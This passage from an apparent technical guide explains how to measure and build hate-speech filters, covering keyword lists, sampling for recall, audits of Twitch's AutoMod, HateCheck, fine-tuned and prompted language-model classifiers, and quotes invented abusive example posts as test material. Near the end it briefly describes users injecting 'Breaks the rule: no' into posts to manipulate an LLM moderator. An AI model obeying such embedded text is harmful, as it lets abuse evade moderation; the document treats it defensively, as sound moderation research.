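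Keyword sampling, the method used to build the Davidson dataset, yields the most explicit abuse per hour of labelling. It can estimate the precision of the search words, but not their recall. It can also inflate classifiers' scores. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that published scores on popular datasets dropped sharply in more realistic tests. The problem was worst for datasets built from focused searches, and it was worse for datasets with more implicit abuse than for those with less.

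An evaluator who wants to know what a list misses can save labour by sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately and then weighting the results. This does use the list, but it keeps the rule's purpose, because every unflagged post still has a known chance of selection. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 posts a month and its list flags 2,000. Annotators read 400 of the flagged posts and find 240 abusive, or 60%, which implies 1,200 abusive posts among all 2,000. They also read 2,000 of the 98,000 unflagged posts and find 20 abusive, or 1%, which implies 980 more. The estimated recall is

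1,200 / (1,200 + 980) = 55%

Without the weights, the annotators would count 240 caught and 20 missed, and report a recall of 92%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from those 20 missed posts, found in a sample of 2,000 unflagged posts. The true share of abusive posts among the unflagged ones could plausibly be from 0.65% to 1.5%, which puts recall between about 44% and 65%. Any extra labelling should therefore go to the unflagged posts.

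### Audits of filters in use

Outsiders can test a platform's filter without knowing how it works by sending it labelled messages and recording what it blocks. Shukla and colleagues tested Twitch's AutoMod this way in December 2024 and January 2025. They opened test streams that no outside viewers could see. One program posted messages to the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held. They turned on all the filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest setting.

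The main test used more than 107,000 messages from four datasets. SBIC consists mostly of real social media posts, and the *Latent Hatred* dataset consists of tweets. People wrote the DynaHate messages to fool classifiers. A language model wrote the ToxiGen messages, which are mostly implicit.

| Dataset | Hateful messages flagged | Benign messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
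| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| *Latent Hatred* | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod flagged few benign messages in the two implicit datasets, but it missed more than 90% of the hateful ones. On DynaHate, it flagged hateful and benign messages at equal rates, which is no better than chance. Nearly 73% of the benign DynaHate messages it flagged contained profanity. Across the datasets, about 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity.

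Those figures show that AutoMod's decisions correlated with strong language, but hateful messages with and without swearing also differ in other ways. The earlier test, in which AutoMod blocked every message once it contained a slur, isolates the effect of slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful SBIC messages that AutoMod had missed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced each neutral group name with a slur for the same group. AutoMod was right to block the new versions, since the slur made each message worse, but the originals were already hateful.

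The researchers also tested how often AutoMod wrongly flags harmless messages, using 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote harmless sentences around them, such as educational or empowering statements. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest one, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. These percentages apply to harmless uses of the tested phrases, not to ordinary chat, because the researchers chose phrases that were likely to be wrongly flagged.

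AutoMod was also easy to evade. Some kinds of altered spelling cut the share of sensitive phrases it caught from 100% to 4%, though it still recognised most disguised spellings of the best-known slurs.

The audit can't completely separate the classifier's effects from those of Twitch's word lists. Some messages, most of them containing particular slurs, reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. The researchers suspect that an earlier blocklist filter removed them.

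Other commercial moderation services make similar mistakes. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five of them. All five missed implicit hate and wrongly flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate.

### A false positive that an appeal did not correct

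A case from Kenya shows how human review can fail to correct a list's mistake. Before the African Union chose a new chairperson in February 2025, a Facebook user commented on a post about Rigathi Gachagua, a Kenyan politician who had endorsed a candidate. The comment said that his statement was meant for "tugeges", a mocking name for his supporters. Meta, which owns Facebook, had added the word to its slur list in January 2024, believing it meant "retarded Kikuyu". The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group. Meta's software removed the comment and gave the user a strike.

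The user appealed, and a human moderator upheld the removal. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions. According to the Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, many Kenyans had come to use the word for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty, whatever their ethnicity. After the Board asked about the word, Meta took it off the list in July 2025 and restored the comment, five months after the user posted it. The Board ruled that the word should not have counted as a slur when the user wrote the comment, and arguably not even when Meta listed it.

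The moderator had followed Meta's internal guidance, which classified the word as a slur. An evaluator who took that decision as the correct label would have counted the removal as a success. People who label a test set therefore need to judge what each post means without seeing the list or knowing what the filter did.

They also need to know how people used a word locally at the time of the post. Kenya's cohesion commission said in 2023 that it did not plan to ban "tugeges", but in 2024 it called the word hurtful and dehumanising when people use it for political opponents. In the Oversight Board interview *The Most Important Thing Was to Show That Systems Within Platforms Actually Work* (2026), Rachel Olpengs of a Kenyan free-expression coalition said she expected other words to change meaning in the coming election campaign. A test set should record the date of each post because a label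 from one election may be wrong by the next.

### Paired cases

A sample of real posts may contain only a handful of reclaimed slurs or veiled threats, too few to show how a system handles them. Evaluators can write extra cases in pairs that differ in one feature. For the forum in the earlier examples, two pairs might be:

- "Lorvians are scum." / "Stop saying that Lorvians are scum."
- "The Lorvians came in March. The burglaries began in April." / "The Lorvians came in March. The swallows came in April."

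The first post in each pair is abusive and the second is not. A list that contains "scum" flags both posts in the first pair and neither in the second, so it gets half of the four posts right. Flagging every post would also get half right. A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the system gets both posts right, and by that measure the list scores zero.

The best-known test of this kind is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers chose 29 features to test, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful cases, such as threats, slurs and implicit insults. The other 11 contain harmless cases for contrast, such as reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and abuse of objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower"). The researchers wrote most of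 the cases as templates and filled in the names of seven groups, so that each group appeared equally often.

Five trained annotators judged each of the original 3,901 cases. Their agreement score was 0.93, which is close to perfect. The researchers removed 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful. The researchers had excluded humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

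Röttger and colleagues tested four systems in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were BERT language models, one fine-tuned on Davidson's data and the other on Founta's. The other two were commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of cases each system classified correctly.

| Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
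| All hateful | 76% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
| All non-hateful | 36% | 49% | 48% | 87% |
| Implicit insults | 71% | 61% | 85% | 0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |

Perspective caught most of the implicit insults, so it did more than look up slurs. But it also flagged 96% of the sentences that negated hate and 84% of the counterspeech that quoted hate. An evaluator who tested only the hateful cases would have ranked it far ahead of the other systems and missed these false positives, its main fault. Later systems have done better on HateCheck, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten more languages.

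Overall accuracy on such a test is not a reliable forecast of performance on real posts. Since 69% of the cases are hateful, a program that flagged everything would be right 69% of the time, more often than either BERT model (63% and 60%). HateCheck's implicit insults, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo, are also short and fairly plain. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that the system lacks a particular weakness. They recommend using the cases alongside a sample of real posts, and evaluators should report the two results separately.

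### Guidelines and disagreement

Annotators need written guidelines that define abuse, give examples of hard cases and explain how to treat a slur. Davidson and colleagues told their workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Some labels still looked wrong, apparently because the workers had skimmed the tweets. They had marked as hateful one tweet in which a user asked why nobody was boycotting a sports team with a racist name.

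Founta and colleagues gave their workers only brief definitions, and Yin and Zubiaga found that labels followed keywords more closely in the resulting dataset than in the other two. For example, the workers labelled a tweet as hateful although its writer had used a reclaimed slur without hostility. When annotators react to keywords, a blocklist's measured precision rises because some of its false positives match their mistakes and are counted as correct. If the annotators also overlook implicit abuse, the list's measured recall rises too, because the abuse it misses isn't counted.

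A small trial can reveal confusing instructions before they spoil thousands of labels. Founta and colleagues began with 300 tweets and seven labels, including "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive". They then asked 10 to 20 people to judge each of 88 inappropriate tweets, and found that the workers couldn't tell those three labels apart. Agreement improved after the researchers merged the three and dropped "cyberbullying", which people rarely chose. In the full dataset, at least four of the five workers agreed on 56% of the tweets. On 7.5%, the winning label had only two votes.

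Annotators will probably disagree most often about implicit abuse, since they have to infer the hostility. HateCheck could discard unclear cases because it was designed for clean tests of particular features. An evaluator measuring recall should keep such posts, because dropping them removes much of the abuse that lists miss and makes every system look better.

When annotators disagree, the evaluator should ask each for a short reason. If they lacked context, the evaluator can show them the conversation or, if nobody can recover it, put the post in a separate group. If the guidelines don't cover the case, someone should amend them and have similar posts relabelled. If some annotators missed a code word or stereotype that others recognised, the evaluator should ask someone who knows the group or the community, because adding more annotators who don't know the code would only outvote those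 who do.

If informed people still disagree, the evaluator should keep every vote and report results at more than one level of agreement. Suppose five people judge each post. All five call 60 posts abusive, and three or four of them call another 40 abusive. A list catches 45 of the first 60 but only 10 of the other 40. Its recall is 75% on the unanimous posts and 55% on all 100 posts that a majority called abusive. Shukla and colleagues saw the same pattern with AutoMod, which caught 19% of the SBIC posts that all annotators found offensive and a smaller share when they included posts that divided the annotators.

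### How many posts to label

Even a well-chosen sample gives only a rough estimate if it is small. If a system catches 70 of 100 abusive posts, its measured recall is 70%, but its true recall could plausibly be between about 60% and 78%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if evaluators drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many posts, so catching 280 of 400 abusive posts would narrow it to about 65% to 74%.

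The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of abusive posts, 100 in this example, rather than the size of the whole test set. If 1% of posts are abusive, a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 50 abusive ones. If the evaluator also wants separate figures for sarcasm, threats and stereotypes, each category needs at least 100 abusive posts.

False positives are rarer, so measuring them takes larger samples. Suppose a system flags none of 300 innocent posts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all innocent posts, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The rate is therefore probably under 1%, but the test can't show that it is zero. On a platform with a million innocent posts a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 wrongly flagged posts daily. As a rule of thumb, if a system flags none of n innocent posts, its false positive rate is probably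 below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is probably under 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent posts with none flagged.

Test cases made from the same template provide less evidence than the same number of independently written cases. In HateCheck, 3,495 of the original 3,901 cases came from 460 templates, and a system that misclassifies a sentence about one of the seven target groups may make the same mistake when the sentence is about the other six. For such cases, the number of templates is a safer measure of sample size than the number of cases.

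To compare a list with a classifier, the evaluator should run both on the same posts and look at those where they differ. Suppose the list catches 70 of 100 abusive posts and the classifier catches 78, with 14 caught only by the classifier and 6 only by the list. If the two systems were equally good, each of those 20 posts would be equally likely to be caught by either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. The classifier may well be better, but 100 abusive posts are too few to be confident of it. The evaluator should also compare them on innocent posts, where a small difference in the rate of false flags can affect far more people.

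## Fine-tuning a classifier on labelled posts

A classifier fine-tuned on labelled posts can in principle recognise abuse that uses no blocklisted words, but many such classifiers have learned little more than a list of bad words. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this.

### How the training works

Most developers start with an encoder such as BERT, a language model that converts text into vectors, or lists of numbers. The encoder splits a post into words and pieces of words and gives each one a starting vector. A series of layers then revises every vector using the vectors around it. By the last layer, "scum" has a different vector in "skim the scum off the stock" than in "those people are scum".

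The encoder also produces a vector for the whole post, h. Fine-tuning adds a final layer that turns h into a probability of abuse:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The layer multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For three or more classes, such as abusive, offensive and normal, a similar formula gives a probability for each.

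Training compares these probabilities with the labels by calculating the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

N is the number of posts, yᵢ is 1 if post i is abusive and 0 if it is innocent, and pᵢ is the classifier's probability that post i is abusive. An abusive post that gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. It repeats this for each batch of posts, usually changing the encoder's weights as well as those of the final layer.

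A classifier memorises its examples if it is trained too much. Developers therefore hold back some labelled posts and stop training when the classifier's score on those posts no longer improves.

Such a classifier can catch abuse that contains no listed words because words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. If it has learned that "an infestation of Lorvians" is abusive, it will probably also score "a plague of Lorvians" highly, even if "plague" never appeared in the labelled posts. The vectors also reflect combinations of words. In "The Lorvians came in March. The burglaries began in April.", the encoder can represent the link between the two sentences, which no list of single words can do.

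### Why a classifier may learn the list anyway

A classifier can often lower its loss fastest by learning the slurs. If abusive and offensive tweets both count as violations, 89% of the Founta tweets that contain a word from Yin and Zubiaga's list are violations, and 92% of those without one are normal. A classifier can therefore remove much of the loss by learning the listed words and calling everything else harmless. The remaining loss comes largely from implicit abuse and innocent swearing, which are harder to learn because they are rarer and more varied.

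Yin and Zubiaga tested this in 2022 by fine-tuning BERT on each of their three datasets. The classifier labelled tweets as abusive, offensive or normal, so macro-F1 is an average over three classes. Each figure is the mean of eight training runs.

| Training data | Tested on AbuseEval | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Davidson | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
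| Founta | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Both of the other datasets | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

BERT scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on new tweets from the dataset it had trained on, but between 0.47 and 0.63 on a dataset it had not trained on. Part of the drop comes from the datasets' different definitions of abuse. Training on two outside datasets instead of one raised the score by at most 0.03.

BERT's errors depended heavily on keywords. In all three datasets, it tended to classify a tweet as normal if it contained no listed word, even when the annotators had labelled it abusive. It also classified some innocent tweets as offensive because they contained a listed word. This second error was most common on Founta, where listed words predict the label best. It was much rarer on Davidson, where nearly all the normal tweets contain a listed word, so BERT had been trained on thousands of innocent uses.

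In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate. BERT caught all the implicit abuse in AbuseEval, but with a precision of 14%. On the *Latent Hatred* tweets it caught 87%, with a precision of 37%. Flagging every post would give about the same precision on each dataset.

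This looks like the opposite of Yin and Zubiaga's result, but it probably has the same cause. A classifier that relies on slurs can't separate implicit abuse from innocent posts, because neither contains slurs. It gives both similar scores, and factors such as the share of abuse in the training data may determine whether those scores fall above or below the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues built CADET, a system that represents a post's intent, target and style separately. They trained it to classify a post the same way when its style changes from explicit to implicit. On AbuseEval it caught 67% of the implicit abuse with a precision of 68%. If about 14% of the test posts were abusive, as BERT's result suggests, its false positive rate was around 5%. These tests changed the style of the abuse but not the dataset, so they are easier than tests on posts from another platform.

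### Posts written to fool the classifier

If slurs predict the labels in a training set too well, a developer can add posts where they don't. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) employed 20 annotators over four months to write such posts. The researchers began with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, fine-tuned on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 entries. Annotators typed in new posts, saw at once how the classifier labelled them and looked for ones it got wrong. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the new posts, and the annotators looked for errors in the new version. Four rounds produced the DynaHate dataset of 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Shukla and colleagues later used it to test Twitch's filter.

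In the last three rounds, half of the entries were edited copies of others. An annotator changed as little as possible to reverse the label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council" or by negating an attack. Since the two versions share most of their words, a classifier must learn what the change means to label both correctly.

The first classifier misclassified 49% of the hateful entries and 65% of the innocent ones. The classifier used in the fourth round misclassified 32% of the hateful entries and 24% of the innocent ones, although the annotators had become more skilled by then. On the separate HateCheck test, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. The final classifier flagged 7% of the harmless cases, while Google's Perspective flagged 52%. The comparison somewhat favours the final classifier, because in the second round the researchers told annotators about known weaknesses,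 many of which HateCheck also tests.

The second classifier's new training data came from the first round, which had no edited pairs and was 65% hateful. The classifier caught 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases but wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless ones, more than its predecessor did. Adding difficult hateful posts without enough difficult harmless ones may have made it flag more posts, whether hateful or not.

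Subtle abuse also remained hard to detect. In the fourth round, the classifier missed 45% of the entries that Vidgen and colleagues classed as animosity, their category for implicit hostility, compared with 18% of threats.

Employing people to write posts is slow, so Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write the statements in *ToxiGen*. They collected harmless and subtly hostile sentences about each of 13 minority groups, then gave GPT-3 several of the same kind at a time so that it would write another like them. The resulting 274,186 statements were about half toxic and half benign, and 98% contained no slur or swearword.

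A classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity, just as it can with a slur. In the SBIC dataset of social media posts, more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people are toxic. ToxiGen mentions each group in about as many benign statements as toxic ones, so a group's name doesn't predict the label.

For about 14,000 statements, the researchers also used a classifier to steer GPT-3. As GPT-3 generated each word, their program favoured continuations that were plausible English and likely to be misclassified. It steered hostile statements towards a "benign" score and harmless ones towards a "toxic" score.

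Fine-tuning existing classifiers on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements generated by GPT-3, improved their performance on three datasets of human-written posts by 7% to 19%. These figures don't separate gains from catching more abuse from gains from fewer false flags. ToxiGen's labels are also imperfect, because each one records what the researchers prompted GPT-3 to write. When people checked a sample, they judged 94.5% of the statements labelled toxic to be hate speech.

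### Contrastive learning

A developer can also change the loss instead of the posts. Cross-entropy depends only on the final probability. Contrastive learning adds a second loss based on the distances between the posts' vectors, so training moves some vectors closer together and others further apart.

Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, use annotators' descriptions of what hateful posts imply. For the post about March and April, the description might be "Lorvians are burglars". The program measures the distance d₁ between the vectors of the post and the description. It also finds an innocent post that is almost as close, such as "The Lorvians came in March. We held a welcome supper.", and measures its distance from the abusive post, d₂. The extra loss is

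L_triplet = max(0, d₁ − d₂ + α)

where α is the margin by which the innocent post should be further away. If d₁ is 0.30, d₂ is 0.35 and α is 0.20, the loss is 0.15. Training lowers it by moving the abusive post towards its implied meaning and away from the post about the supper. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus a quarter of this amount.

The researchers compared their method with plain cross-entropy and three earlier contrastive methods, using the same encoders and settings throughout. When they trained on the *Latent Hatred* tweets, the best contrastive method raised macro-F1 on unseen datasets by about 0.06 to 0.08 over cross-entropy alone, but the best gain was less than 0.03 when they trained on SBIC. No method scored highest in every comparison, and the highest macro-F1 on any unseen dataset was only 0.65.

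One post the classifier missed called immigrants rats. Of the two posts with the most similar vectors, one condemned such talk and the other was "Rats are disgusting". The vectors still reflected the topic more than the writer's attitude.

### Larger encoders

Replacing BERT with a much larger model has brought bigger gains. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned embedding models, which are trained to give similar texts similar vectors. Several of these models are built from large language models. The largest, NV-Embed, has 7 billion weights, about 60 times as many as the standard version of BERT. To save memory, they fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

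The table compares macro-F1 for classifiers trained on the *Latent Hatred* tweets. The first three columns show scores on other datasets, and the last shows scores on held-out tweets from *Latent Hatred*. SharedCon and LAHN are contrastive methods from 2024. HateBERT is BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities.

| Classifier | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | *Latent Hatred* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
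| BERT, cross-entropy only | 0.57 | 0.53 | – | 0.78 |
| BERT with SharedCon | 0.65 | 0.59 | – | 0.78 |
| HateBERT with Muhamad and Sari's method | 0.65 | 0.61 | – | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa with LAHN | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| NV-Embed, classification layers only | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The first three rows are from Muhamad and Sari and the rest from Cheremetiev and colleagues. The two teams used slightly different versions of SBIC and DynaHate, so small differences between their results mean little.

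All six classifiers score between 0.76 and 0.81 on the dataset they trained on, so a developer can't choose well between them from those scores alone. The largest model beats plain BERT by 0.20 on both of the unseen datasets where the two can be compared. Training only the classification layers takes less compute and lowers the score by only 0.01 on the training dataset, but by 0.04 to 0.08 on the unseen ones.

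Size does not explain the whole gain. Qwen3-8B, a general language model slightly larger than NV-Embed, scored only 0.64 on SBIC, 0.57 on DynaHate and 0.71 on ToxiGen after fine-tuning. Large models' original training data may also have included public test posts. The researchers found no mention of these four datasets in the embedding models' training details, so this is less likely but still possible.

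Accuracy and macro-F1 on the unseen datasets don't separate missed abuse from false flags. NV-Embed's false positive rate on new posts from the dataset it had trained on was between 9% and 16%, depending on the dataset. On the *Latent Hatred* tweets, it caught 80% of the implicit hate and flagged 14% of the innocent tweets. BERTweet, a smaller encoder trained on tweets, caught 82% and flagged 21%. NV-Embed therefore made a third fewer false flags at almost the same recall.

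If the same rates held on a platform where 1% of posts were abusive, then in every 10,000 posts NV-Embed would catch 80 of the 100 abusive ones but still wrongly flag about 1,400 others, for a precision of about 5%.

### Separate detectors for separate kinds of abuse

Some researchers doubt that one classifier can learn every kind of implicit abuse. *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach* (Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, 2022) presents a detector for a single sentence form, in which an identity group is the subject of a negative verb. Such sentences can be abusive ("Gay people are contaminating our planet") or harmless ("Women dread return of Taliban overseas"). The researchers collected 2,221 of them from Twitter, 56% of them abusive. None contained a word from the researchers' lexicon of abusive words, so a blocklist made from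 that lexicon would have flagged none of them.

Their detector lets a sentence through if it seems to report a single event, as a headline does. Otherwise, it flags the sentence if the verb presents the group as a wrongdoer, as "betray" and "terrorize" do. It also flags sentences that attribute to the group an attitude most people would reject, such as a dislike of peace. It should therefore pass "Lorvians vandalise bus shelter on Mill Street" and flag "Lorvians vandalise everything they touch".

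The researchers compared these rules with Perspective and with RoBERTa classifiers trained on existing datasets. None of the systems had trained on the test sentences. The last row shows how well one annotator's judgements matched the majority vote of five.

| System | Abusive sentences flagged | Innocent sentences flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on Founta | 61% | 44% | 0.59 |
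| RoBERTa trained on SBIC | 90% | 74% | 0.62 |
| Perspective | 65% | 41% | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa trained on *Latent Hatred* | 58% | 33% | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | 98% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Rules | 76% | 32% | 0.72 |
| Rules and DynaHate classifier together | 75% | 27% | 0.74 |
| One human annotator | 85% | 22% | 0.82 |

The specialised rules caught 76% of the abuse, while the *Latent Hatred* classifier caught 58%. This is a fair comparison because both wrongly flagged almost the same share of innocent sentences.

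The classifier trained on DynaHate did badly on innocent sentences, even though Vidgen's team had designed that dataset partly to reduce these mistakes. Wiegand and colleagues found that more than 80% of the dataset's innocent entries about these groups quoted abuse, contained a negation or were simply positive or neutral. Few were plain negative statements, such as that a group mourns or fears something, so the classifier flagged most such statements. It was still useful as a check on the other system, because flagging a sentence only when both systems did lowered the false positive rate from 32% to 27% and recall by only one percentage point.

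The researchers also fine-tuned a multilingual encoder on the 2,221 English sentences and tested it on 970 German ones that they had collected in the same way. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.71 for a German version of the rules and 0.60 and 0.64 for classifiers trained on general German datasets. The German test used the same sentence form as the English training data, so the result does not extend to sarcasm or threats.

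A platform would need many such detectors and a way to choose among them. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) sort posts by whether their meaning is plain, depends on a hidden target or requires missing context, and send each group to a different system. They report strong results on four datasets. But the system for hidden targets trains on the test posts, using its own predicted labels, so its scores are a poor measure of how well it would work on new posts.

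### Choosing the training posts

No particular number of labelled posts is always enough. The first classifier in Vidgen's experiment had trained on about 469,000 entries, and annotators still fooled it with 55% of the entries they wrote. But a few thousand sentences were enough for a classifier to learn one narrow form of abuse. Yin and Zubiaga report that, in earlier studies, dataset size had surprisingly little effect on how well classifiers performed on other datasets.

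To find out whether it needs more data, a team can train one classifier on half of its labelled posts and another on all of them. It can then compare the two classifiers' recall at the same false positive rate, on posts from a different source or a later month. If doubling the data hardly helps, the team should label different kinds of posts. The table lists four kinds that many training sets lack.

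| Posts to add | Invented example | Mistake they should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse without a listed word | "Count your spoons after a Lorvian visits." | Missing implicit abuse |
| Innocent posts with a listed word | "Skim the scum off the stock." | Flagging a word whatever its use |
| Innocent negative posts about a group | "Lorvians fear another flood." | Flagging any bad news about a group |
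| Pairs with opposite labels | "Lorvians ruin every street." / "Potholes ruin every street." | Judging by the shared words |

Innocent posts are easy to find by searching for listed words and group names. Implicit abuse is harder to find, but the posts that a list missed in an earlier measurement are a good start. Yin and Zubiaga cite two studies that found more implicit abuse in unlabelled posts and improved their classifiers by adding it to the training data.

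If people write the extra posts, the team should use all the posts by some of the writers only for testing. Vidgen and colleagues saw performance drop substantially when they did this, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned the writers' habits. They also banned templates such as "[group] are [insult]", because a classifier soon learns to recognise them.

### Testing for reliance on keywords

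A developer can test whether a classifier has merely learned the list by replacing the listed words in abusive posts and comparing the scores before and after. The posts must still be abusive after the edit. For example, "Lorvian scum should be burned out of their homes" can become "Lorvian families should be burned out of their homes". If the average score drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the classifier is responding mostly to the threat. If it drops to 0.30, the classifier was relying on listed words such as "scum".

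People need to check the edited posts, because removing a slur sometimes removes the abuse too. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets without slurs or open insults, and kept only 375 after people checked that the meaning was unchanged. On these tweets, classifiers trained only on explicit hate had macro-F1 scores between 0.55 (HateXplain, an older hate speech classifier) and 0.76 (CADET).

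Any edit can shift a score slightly, so the developer should also swap an unlisted word in each post, such as "homes" for "houses", and measure the change in score. Only a clearly larger drop from editing the listed words is evidence that the classifier relies on them.

The same test works in reverse on innocent posts. "Skim the froth off the stock" can become "Skim the scum off the stock", which is just as harmless. If the new version crosses the threshold, the classifier is reacting to the word regardless of its meaning, as the list does. The developer should count how many posts cross the threshold in each direction, because the average score can change little even when the classifier flags a very different set of posts.

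## Prompting a language model with a policy and a few examples

Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of labelled posts, and when a forum changes its rules, someone has to relabel many of them. With a large language model, moderators can instead write their rules in plain language, add a few labelled posts and ask the model to judge each new post. When the rules change, they edit the prompt.

### From a policy to a score

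A prompt for the forum might look like this:

```
Decide whether the last post breaks this rule.

Rule: Members may not attack people for their nationality,
religion, race, sex, sexuality or disability. This covers insults,
threats and dehumanising comparisons, including implied ones.
Members may report crimes, criticise governments and quote abuse
in order to condemn it.

Post: Another swarm of Lorvians has settled on Mill Street.
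Reason: "Swarm" likens Lorvian people to insects.
Breaks the rule: yes

Post: Please stop calling them a swarm of Lorvians.
Reason: The writer objects to the comparison.
Breaks the rule: no

Post: The Lorvians came in March. The burglaries began in April.
Reason: The writer implies that Lorvians are burglars.
Breaks the rule: yes

Post: The Lorvians came in March. We held a welcome supper.
Reason: The writer describes a friendly event.
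Breaks the rule: no

Post: [the new post goes here]
Reason:
```

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Here the model would write a reason and then a "yes" or "no", so the reason can affect the label. If the prompt asked for the label first, the model could only justify a label it had already written. In either order, a convincing reason may not describe what produced the label.

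The reasons models give are still useful for finding unclear rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and had them cite the parts of Bluesky's policy behind their decisions. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. When two of the researchers reviewed the models' disagreements, their agreement about which model had decided better was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Moderators who see such a pattern should probably rewrite the rule before concluding that a model is at fault.

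To set a threshold, the forum needs a number. Before a model writes its answer, it calculates a score for every token that could come next. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn the scores for "yes" and "no" into a single value:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is −0.4, s is 0.83. The researchers flag anything above 0.5, but an operator can choose another threshold, as with a fine-tuned classifier. Adjusting the threshold works best when the model answers without first writing a reason. If it writes a reason first, s is often close to 0 or 1 because the reason has nearly determined the answer, so moving the threshold changes little.

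Some commercial services don't provide token scores, so the forum has to request a numerical score in the prompt. One output format in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that follow a policy in the prompt, requires a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. Like any classifier's score, this number isn't necessarily a probability, so the forum still has to choose its threshold using labelled posts.

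Members can also try to manipulate the model by writing "Breaks the rule: no" in their posts. Sending the policy and the post in separate messages makes this harder but not impossible.

### What examples add to a definition

Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's, but even long policies leave some cases undecided. The forum's rule covers implied attacks but doesn't define how strong a hint must be to count as one. The post about March and April shows that placing two facts side by side can be enough, while the post about the supper shows that mentioning the Lorvians' arrival is not. If the moderators replaced the burglary post with an open threat, the model might start to let such insinuations through.

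The examples in the mock prompt come in pairs with opposite labels, as many DynaHate entries do. The forum could add a pair for any other case its moderators argue about, such as a news report that a Lorvian has been arrested.

The number and balance of examples can also change how much a model flags. In *Exploring Implicit Abusive Speech Detection*, Gerritsen (2025) prompted Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion weights, to label the 860 test tweets of AbuseEval, of which 21% are abusive. When asked only for a label and given no examples, the model caught about 70% of the abusive tweets and flagged about 24% of the innocent ones. With 24 examples, half of them abusive, it caught about 79% and flagged about 34%. The even split may have made the model answer "abusive" too often. But when the prompt also asked for a short explanation, adding the 24 examples reduced the share of innocent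 tweets flagged from about 21% to 18%, while the share of abusive tweets caught stayed at about 65%. These rates are calculated from Gerritsen's F1 scores, and rounding could shift them by a few points.

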